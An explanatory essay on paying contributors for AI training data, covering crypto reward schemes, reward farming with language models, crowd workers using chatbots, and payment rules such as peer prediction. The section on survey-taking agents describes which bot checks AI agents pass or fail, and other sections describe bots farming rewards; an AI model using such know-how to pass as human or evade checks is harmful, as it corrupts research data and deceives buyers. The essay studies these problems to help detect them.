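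The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the reward. To check this, Yang and colleagues looked at the four weeks before the payment and accepted a comparison if the groups had moved apart in no more than one of those weeks. They made 81 comparisons, covering nine kinds of activity and nine events such as receiving a DEGEN tip or linking a wallet, and 12 failed the check.

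DEGEN rewards led people to post more, and so did tips in three of the five tokens. MOXIE rewards also appeared to, but that comparison failed the check. Farcaster's dollar payments had no detectable effect on the number of posts or replies. Yang and colleagues measured quality by how many likes and reposts a user received. Only DEGEN tips and the dollar payments increased likes. No payment increased reposts, and all three reward schemes reduced them. People who got dollar payments more often also tended to get more likes and fewer reposts, perhaps because they were writing posts that are quick to enjoy but not worth sharing.

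Likes and reposts are rough measures of quality, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A careful technical answer may get three likes, and its value may become clear long after the four-week study. Farcaster's users are also unusually interested in cryptocurrency.

Yang and colleagues found matches for only 15,100 of the 47,748 people paid in DEGEN and 7,217 of the 28,181 paid in dollars. Someone who posts far more than anyone else is hard to match, so the results may leave out many of the highest earners. They also adjusted for changes in a user's other activity after the reward. If a reward brought someone followers, and the followers brought likes, this adjustment could hide part of the reward's effect on likes. The study is good evidence that tokens can increase the number of posts, but weaker evidence about their quality.

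### Paying people to post on X

In 2025 several cryptocurrency companies ran similar schemes on X, a platform they didn't own. The best known was Kaito, which used AI to track what people were saying about cryptocurrency projects and gave users points, called "yaps", for posting. People in the industry called such services InfoFi, short for "information finance".

X ended this on 15 January 2026 by cutting off the apps' access to its data and systems. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed the apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam" (The Block, *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies*, 2026). He expected the site to improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore". Kaito closed Yaps, and its rival Cookie ended its own scheme, Snaps (Shahid, *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects*, 2026). Kaito's token fell from $0.70 to $0.55 (ForkLog,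 2026). The OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the same account.

The size of the problem is less certain. Coinspeaker's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* reported that bots generated 7.75 million posts about cryptocurrency on 9 January, an increase of 1,224%, which would imply a usual level of roughly 585,000 a day. It attributed the increase to the reward schemes, but a single day's spike could have other causes, such as a sudden price change. If X published daily counts from before and after the ban, it would be much easier to tell how many of the bots were there for the rewards.

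Kaito's users could flood X with posts without a large stake, using a language model and a scheme that paid for posting, so the same thing could happen if the payment were in dollars. The best test of whether paying in dollars makes a difference is Farcaster's weekly payments in dollar-backed USDC. They were about as unequal as the DEGEN rewards, with a Gini coefficient of 0.86 against 0.84, so the inequality doesn't seem to come from paying people in a volatile token. Unlike DEGEN, though, the dollar payments didn't increase posting.

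These results don't show that dollars are immune to farming, because the median recipient got $111 from DEGEN and only $1 from Farcaster, so there was much less to farm on Farcaster. Farcaster's secret formula also left out wealth. A fair test would pay two randomly chosen groups the same value under the same rule, one in dollars and one in tokens. I know of no platform that has done this.

Tokens do make some problems worse. They allow larger payouts, and when their price rises they can attract people who care only about the reward. Li and Palanisamy found that sign-ups to Steemit rose and fell with the price of STEEM. Farcaster's sign-ups jumped around the time of token giveaways and launches but hardly changed when the company cut its registration fee from $7 to $5, then $3, then $2.

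### What each defence costs

Stake works well against fake accounts, but people can rent it out, and it favours those who were already rich or joined early. A fee for each account is simpler. A $2 yearly fee should deter someone who expects to earn $1, but it would not deter a farmer who expected DEGEN's median of $111. A fee high enough to deter farmers would also keep out many of the ordinary contributors the scheme was meant to pay.

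A platform that checked people's identities could limit each person to one account and count everyone's vote equally, regardless of stake. This would deal with both fake accounts and large holders. However, it would exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee writing about her boss. Checks also cost money. Three-quarters of the people Farcaster paid received its $1 minimum, so a $1 check could use up the whole payment. An identity check also doesn't show who wrote a post, since a real person can paste in a chatbot's text or rent his account to someone else.

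Caps limit how much a single recipient can take. Farcaster never pays anyone more than $300 a week, and its largest recipient got about 0.3% of the total, compared with 1% for DEGEN's. But caps give reward farmers a reason to open more accounts, so they need to be combined with an identity check or a fee. They also underpay the few people who have a lot of valuable material. Someone with 10,000 hours of recordings in a rare language would have little reason to supply more than the first few hundred.

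In nomination schemes such as DEGEN's, people judge each other's posts, which makes it harder for a bot to earn money simply by posting. But friends can nominate each other, and large accounts can sell nominations. DEGEN's developers reported abuse. Users also nominated posts by replying with messages such as "100 $DEGEN", which filled conversations with text of little use to readers or AI developers.

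MOXIE let users who earned rewards pass on a portion, for example 20%, to their followers. Yang and colleagues credit this with reducing inequality, because MOXIE tips had the lowest Gini coefficient of any payment they studied, 0.72. But the tips came to only about $86,000, while the rewards themselves came to $1.66 million and had a Gini coefficient of 0.92. Tips were about 5% of the money, too little to change the overall distribution much. Sharing a larger portion would give reward farmers a reason to create accounts that follow every high earner.

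A platform can also change its scoring rule when people learn to exploit it. Steemit reduced the rewards for votes cast in the first 30 minutes after a post appeared, so that bots couldn't profit by voting before anyone had read it. Li and Palanisamy found a spike in votes 1,803 seconds after publication, in the first block of transactions after the penalty ended. Many users had timed their votes to avoid the penalty. Another spike came six seconds after publication, probably from people or bots who hadn't noticed the rule or didn't care.

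Secret or frequently changing rules are harder to exploit, and Yang and colleagues recommend combining hidden and auditable parts. But contributors can't check hidden rules to see whether they were paid what they were owed, which would be a serious drawback for anyone who supports payment because companies have treated contributors unfairly. Yang and colleagues also suggest delaying part of each payment until it is clear whether a post has lasting value. That would help with quality but make the scheme less useful to people who need the money soon.

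Steemit users can punish abuse with negative votes, but until 2019 casting them meant giving up votes that could have earned money, so this defence relied on the generosity of large holders. Some lent stake to bots that looked for abuse, but a large holder could also use negative votes to silence a critic, or pay a bid bot to do it. Monteoliva Mosteiro describes "downvoting wars" between users.

Software can find some of the bots. Kim and colleagues' best program agreed with the human labels for about 93% of accounts, mainly by recognising repeated templates and small vocabularies. Such a program would still misclassify about 7% of frequent posters, including some people who would lose their income by mistake. It would probably do much worse today, because it learned from bots in 2019 that didn't use language models to write a different post every time.

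### Evidence that a data project resists capture

Steemit's readers could see bad posts, but when a project such as Vana, Grass or Hivemapper sells data to AI developers, the buyer may be the only one who looks at it, and the project may already have paid the contributors. Someone farming rewards might run Grass's software on hundreds of machines made to look like home connections. Vana can confirm that a set of posts came from a Reddit account, but not that a human wrote them. Hivemapper is in a stronger position because its scoring favours new pictures, so the tenth picture of the same street should earn little, though a driver could still try to fake the location.

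The most direct evidence would come from deliberate attacks. A project could hire outsiders to submit 1,000 fake contributions among 1,000 genuine ones and publish how many of each it paid for. It would need to publish both numbers because it could stop every fake by refusing to pay anyone. Suppose a fake file costs two cents to make and the project pays 80 cents for each file it accepts. If it accepts one fake in fifty, someone submitting fakes earns an average of 1.6 cents per file and loses money. If it accepts one in ten, they earn an average of eight cents per file and will make as many as they can. The project would have to repeat the test as methods of faking improved.

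To tell whether farmers or large holders had captured a scheme, a project could measure the gap between each group's share of the payments and its share of the data that buyers accepted. This is a better measure than a Gini coefficient alone, because unequal payments can be fair. If one person supplied a third of the useful recordings in a language, it would be fair for her to get a third of the money. The project could publish the gap for its highest-paid 1% of contributors, and separately for those with the largest stakes, after combining accounts that belong to the same person. It could also search its payment records for rented stake, as Li and Palanisamy did with Steemit's.

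A project could also test the effect of pay by doubling the reward for a random half of its contributors for a month and asking buyers to grade samples without knowing which group they came from. If the better-paid group submitted twice as many files but buyers accepted no more of them, the extra money would have paid for farming.

Grass could use its switch from paying in new tokens to paying in USDC as a test, by publishing how many connections were active and how much usable data they delivered before and after the change. If half the connections disappeared and customers received as much data as before, Grass would have been paying for many connections it didn't need. Some honest users would also leave if their pay fell, so the amount of usable data matters more than the number of people who stay.

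## Does payment improve or damage training data?

Grass's users supply an internet connection, so a change in pay mainly affects how many of them stay. When contributors have to write or judge something, pay can also change how well they do it. Money can persuade a tax lawyer to spend an evening writing down what makes an answer well reasoned, which she is unlikely to do unpaid, and it can keep people contributing after the novelty wears off. But it also attracts people who don't care about the task and will submit whatever takes the least effort and still gets accepted, which is now usually a chatbot's answer. Some people who used to help for free may also lose interest once a company starts paying them.

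### Chatbots doing the paid work

Within months of ChatGPT's release, some crowd workers were using language models to do their paid tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers, and estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In a follow-up on Prolific that July, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated the share at around 30% (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then split 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of reducing it. An estimated 28% used a language model when there were no restrictions, compared with 16% when workers were asked directly not to use AI and saw the abstract as a picture, so that they couldn't copy the text.

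The machine-made summaries kept 40% of each abstract's essential keywords, against 31% for the human ones, and workers who received the direct request kept fewer keywords than the others. But the machine-made summaries were also much more alike. This may not matter to a buyer who only needs a decent summary, but it should matter to an AI developer, which could run the chatbot itself for far less than a worker's wage. The developer pays people for what the chatbot can't supply, such as a different way of putting something or a judgment on whether the chatbot was right.

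By 2025, how much people cheated depended heavily on where the buyer recruited them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms and paid everyone $1.25. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk for using a language model. Since the pay was the same, the difference must come from who uses each platform and how it screens them. Two in five of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

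Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used AI. Still, a polite request not to use AI reduced the number of flagged respondents on Prolific to zero. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting instead, but at least 27% of respondents still seem to have used a language model. Useless answers replaced much of the cheating there. About 29% of respondents gave them, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

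Some machine-made answers from paid crowd workers probably end up in training sets. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written answers, 38 of them to train machine-learning models. Forty-four had noticed machine-made answers. Others probably received them without noticing, since the most experienced researchers noticed them more often. Most of the 44 discarded or labelled the suspect answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents also admitted using AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire.

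### Agents that take surveys by themselves

An AI agent can complete a survey with nobody watching, while a worker who pastes from a chatbot still has to sit at the computer. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents take the same survey 40 times each in early 2026. Human participants had earned £0.75 for it. Six of the agents cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. The other three used free software on a single powerful computer and cost only the electricity.

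Each of the nine agents failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all of them. Cloudflare's automatic bot detection caught none. A trap hidden in the page's code caught the three free agents every time but missed most of the expensive ones. The best clue was the agents' open-ended answers, which differed from people's far more than their clicks and timing did. Several agents ran on small or older models, so the best current agents would probably be harder to spot.

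Estimates of how many online survey respondents are AI agents vary. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and estimates that agents made up 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less of those elsewhere. It reports that most of those it caught behaved more like old-fashioned bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the lead author works for Prolific, a competitor of Mechanical Turk, and the study used Prolific's own detector. In tests, the detector caught all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and flagged none of 124 humans. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 6% to 41% of respondents failed the tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

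The two studies do agree that the platform matters a great deal. In the first, how carefully people answered varied between kinds of platform by several times more than the effect of agents or chatbot help, so ordinary carelessness is the bigger problem for now. Higher pay wouldn't necessarily reduce carelessness or the use of AI, because it also makes faking more profitable. An agent that costs 4 cents to run earns its owner 96 cents from a $1 survey and $1.96 from a $2 one.

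### What machine-made text does to a model

How much this matters depends on what the data is for. The best-known fear is "model collapse", in which each generation of models is worse than the last because it trains on its predecessors' output. Suppose one in 1,000 training sentences is in a rare dialect, and a model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them is in the dialect. If that happens, the dialect is lost if the next model trains only on the new sentences, but it survives, at a lower frequency, if the developer adds them to the old ones.

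Many alarming early results came from experiments that threw away all the old data after every round of training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. A model's errors grow without limit when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when synthetic data is added to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable for models that train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare material, and they say this often hurts minority groups most.

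They also counted eight different definitions of collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a strict one, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model that has collapsed by this definition can still be usable. But the definition is a sensible test for a developer that has paid for human work, because it compares the model the developer got with the one that human data would have produced.

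Synthetic text can even help. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different blends of text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third web pages rewritten by another model and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained only on machine-written textbooks did notably worse. The rewritten pages still contained what people had written, which may be why they worked better. Kang and colleagues tested one generation of models, so their results don't cover what happens after ten.

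These findings suggest that some undetected bot posts in a pretraining set of trillions of words would do limited damage. Human feedback is more vulnerable because its purpose is to check the machine's output. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. Without filtering, the digits degenerated badly. When a checker threw out the poor ones each time, they became sharper and more realistic. But the paper's mathematical analysis shows that over many rounds the model drifts towards the checker's own standards, so unless the checker is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse.

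When a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and submits its choice, the developer pays a human wage but trains its model on the chatbot's preferences, including its mistakes. If the chatbot is an earlier version of the same model, the feedback will tend to confirm what the model already does.

### People who used to help for nothing

Forums, encyclopedias and free software depend on people who contribute because they enjoy it or want to be useful. Paying them can weaken that motivation, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) applies this idea to AI training data and argues that money alone won't sustain good contributions in the long run, though small, well-judged rewards can draw attention to useful behaviour. *To incentivize or not* (2022), a study of token rewards, summarises earlier research in which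 money mostly increased how much people shared, while enjoyment better predicted quality. Farcaster's DEGEN rewards fit this pattern, since recipients posted more but did not get more reposts.

The size of the payment matters too. In experiments published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent Israeli school students from door to door to collect for charity. Students offered a bonus of 1% of the takings collected less than those offered no bonus. Students offered 10% collected more than the 1% group, but no more than the group with no bonus. In a separate test of 50 questions, students with no bonus answered about 28 correctly. A tiny bonus for each correct answer lowered the average to about 23, and a bonus ten times larger raised it to more than 34. A platform that pays its volunteers a fraction of a cent per post could therefore get worse posts than one that pays nothing.

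More recent evidence on free software is much more favourable to payment. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined 41 studies of software developers and other online contributors. It found no sign that people who were paid or who cared about pay reported enjoying the work less, or that enjoyment mattered less in projects that paid. Both would be expected if money drove out enjoyment. Enjoyment was no more strongly related to how much people contributed than rewards such as money, reputation and career prospects.

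But these are correlations, mostly from surveys. People put off by money might already have left, so they wouldn't appear in the data. The main measures were effort and the intention to continue, so the analysis provides little evidence about the quality of the contributions. Much of the money was also very different from a tip. A developer whose firm pays her a salary can work on the project during working hours, while a volunteer has to use her free time. A salary may well help even if a tiny reward per post does harm.

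Not paying contributors can also affect the supply of training data. Photographers on the stock-photo site Unsplash let anyone use their pictures for free, even commercially. In August 2020 the site released a dataset describing 25,000 of the pictures for commercial uses that included training AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared the photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work wasn't. Photographers in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer pictures a month.

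Professionals and successful photographers cut back the most, and people with several pictures in the dataset reacted almost twice as strongly as people with one. They kept posting as usual on Instagram, so they hadn't simply lost interest in photography. The new uploads were about 30% less novel, mainly because the mix of people uploading had changed. Peukert and colleagues estimate that if Unsplash had opened its whole catalogue to commercial AI in this way, the flow of new pictures would have halved.

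None of these photographers were paid for the dataset, so the study doesn't show whether payment would have kept them. They had been giving their pictures away for years, and then the use changed. Some might have stayed for a fee, and others only if they could refuse the new use. Unsplash later introduced a paid subscription service whose licence forbids AI training, so its photographers get both payment and protection, and nobody can separate the two effects.

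Employees may hold back in a similar way. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which American full-time workers shared less of their expertise once they understood that records of their work could train AI to replace them. Workers' preferred remedy was to own their data individually. In the draft paper's economic model, individual ownership ends the withholding, but each person's decision to supply data then harms other workers. For example, if one accountant sells a complete record of how she works, her colleagues also become easier to replace.

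### Paying more or choosing better

It is hard to show that higher pay alone improves the quality of work. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers different rates for sorting pictures and solving word puzzles. Better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate. The study is old and covers simple work. When the work requires rare expertise, pay matters mainly because it persuades experts to take part at all. A surgeon may not be more careful at $200 an hour than at $150.

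Choosing the right people has clearer benefits. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares ways of buying judgments on whether the word "they" in a sentence means one person or several. Crowd workers cost $41 per 100 examples, but 23 of the 41 workers were so inattentive that the researchers had to discard their answers after paying for them, which raised the cost to $93 per 100 usable examples. Students recruited locally cost $69. They were right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English, but there were so few students that the difference could be chance. In the ten-platform study of survey respondents, companies that recruit and manage their own panels similarly charged more but cost the least per good answer.

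Better data can also improve a model directly. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues adapted a large language model into an assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and judges liked its answers at least as much as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. About three-quarters of the examples came from forums and how-to sites, where people had written them for free, and the researchers wrote the rest. The result supports paying someone to select good material, but it doesn't show that writers need to be paid to produce it. Evidence directly linking raters' hourly pay to the quality of the finished model would be much stronger, but these studies don't provide it.

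### How buyers check the work

Known-answer tasks are the most common check on raters' work. The buyer hides questions with settled answers among the real ones and removes raters who get too many wrong. If the right answer to 80% of these questions is "A", a rater who always clicks "A" scores 80% without reading anything, but she scores only 50% if the right answers are split evenly between "A" and "B".

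This check has lost some of its power, because AI agents can now pass nearly all the conventional tests, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. It still catches careless people, including those who use chatbots. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the text, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected users may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. An unusual question can also help identify AI users. When the survey asked whom people would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153.

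Known-answer tasks work badly when the accepted answer is wrong or experts disagree about it, since the buyer may remove the best rater. Overlap, in which several people judge the same item, avoids the need for an answer key. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, at three times the cost. The gain disappears if all three ask the same chatbot, because they will make the same mistakes. A rater who disagrees with the others may also be the only one who has noticed a problem, so for expert work it is better to have a senior person read the disagreements than to take a vote.

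Provenance records show how someone produced the work. A buyer can store who wrote an answer, when, in how many drafts and with which tools, and can log keystrokes and pasting. Xu and Malkin's most useful signal was copying the survey's text and then pasting in text from elsewhere. Such records can be misleading, because someone who prefers to write in a word processor also pastes her answers. They can also be incomplete. On Mechanical Turk, about one in seven people in the no-pasting group had no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the logging. Recording every keystroke is also quite intrusive for a job that pays $1.25.

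Buyers can't rely on software to detect AI writing. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of work. Yet of the 44 researchers who had noticed machine-made answers, 17 had rejected workers' submissions and seven had withheld payment. Some of those workers may have written their answers themselves. A fairer policy is to pay for the work already done, leave the doubtful answers out of the training data and stop offering that person tasks.

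### Paying raters for informative agreement

A buyer can also use pay to check the work, by giving a rater a bonus when her answer matches that of a peer who judged the same item separately. This needs no answer key, but the obvious version barely rewards effort.

Suppose raters mark contract drafts "A" if they are fine and "B" if they contain an error, and earn $1 each time their answer matches a peer's. Peers mark 80% of drafts "A", and so does an honest rater. Her answer matches a peer's on 90% of the drafts she marks "A" and 60% of those she marks "B", so she earns an average of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = $0.84 per draft. A rater who marks everything "A" without opening the file earns $0.80. Reading a draft may take half an hour, but it raises a rater's average pay by only 5%.

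The buyer can fix this by dividing the payment by how common the answer is. A match on "A" then pays 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and a match on "B" pays 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The honest rater earns 0.72 × 1.25 + 0.12 × 5 = 1.50, and the lazy one earns 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.00. Economists call this kind of rule peer prediction.

| What the rater does | Average pay, 1 for any match | Average pay, divided by the answer's frequency |
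|---|---|---|
| Judges each draft honestly | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| Always says "A" | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Always says "B" | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Copies the same chatbot as all her peers | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The buyer can adopt the new rule without spending more by scaling down every payment so that honest raters still average 0.84. The lazy rater then gets 0.56, which is two-thirds of honest pay, compared with 95% under the old rule. An honest rater also has no reason to exaggerate to get the large reward for "B". When she thinks a draft is fine, only one peer in ten will have marked it "B", so before scaling, saying "B" would earn her 0.50 on average and saying "A" would earn 1.125. The buyer should calculate the frequencies from other people's answers on other drafts, so that no rater can influence her own rate.

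The last row of the table shows the rule's main weakness. If every rater pastes the drafts into the same chatbot, and it picks "A" 80% of the time, they always agree and earn more than honest raters would. Peer payment rewards agreement whatever its source, so the buyer still needs some known-answer tasks, or an expert who rereads a random sample. The rule can also penalise exceptional raters. A lawyer who finds an error that all her peers miss gets nothing for that draft, so buyers should match specialists with each other or let them appeal to a reviewer.

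### Which payments do harm, and how to find out

Paying by volume with weak checks does the most obvious damage. Chaimanowong warns that a fund like Shutterstock's, which pays people according to how much they have supplied, may encourage them to submit AI-made pictures in bulk unless the platform can detect them. A bonus for agreeing with the majority encourages raters to guess the most common answer, and very small rewards may put off volunteers. Hourly pay for carefully chosen people avoids much of this, though hourly raters can work slowly or have a chatbot answer for them.

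The effect of retroactive payment on future data depends on what payments people come to expect. If a company pays once, by surprise, for old forum posts, the writers have no reason to change their behaviour. If it pays every year according to how many posts people have written, it is paying by volume.

An experiment running until 31 December 2026 should provide some of the evidence. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes a plan to recruit about 3,000 people on Prolific, with comparison groups elsewhere, to summarise texts, label data and answer other questions. The experiment randomly varies the base pay, the size of any performance bonus, the presence of tools that make AI harder to use, and the threat of a penalty, giving 24 combinations of about 125 people each on Prolific. Comparing them should show whether higher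 pay attracts more honest workers or more cheats, and whether bonuses make people work harder or use a chatbot.

The experiment measured only the answers, not their effect on a model trained on them. To test that effect, a developer could randomly assign qualified lawyers to groups with equal budgets and pay one group by the hour, one per item, one for any agreement and one for informative agreement. A fifth group could get ordinary hourly pay, with the rest of its budget spent on stricter screening. The developer would then train a copy of the same model on each group's data, repeat the training several times to allow for chance, and have independent lawyers grade the models' answers without knowing which model produced them. If the model trained on the screened group's data did best, developers should spend extra money on finding better people before raising anyone's pay.

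Volunteers need a separate test, since most of them would never sign up for a data-work platform. A forum that licenses its posts could randomly divide its regular writers into three equal groups, offering one a share of the income, another the right to keep their posts out of AI training, and the third nothing new. After a year, it could compare how many people in each group were still posting, and ask readers who didn't know the groups to judge a sample of their answers. If the right to refuse kept as many good writers as the money did, the Unsplash photographers were probably objecting more to losing control than to not being paid.
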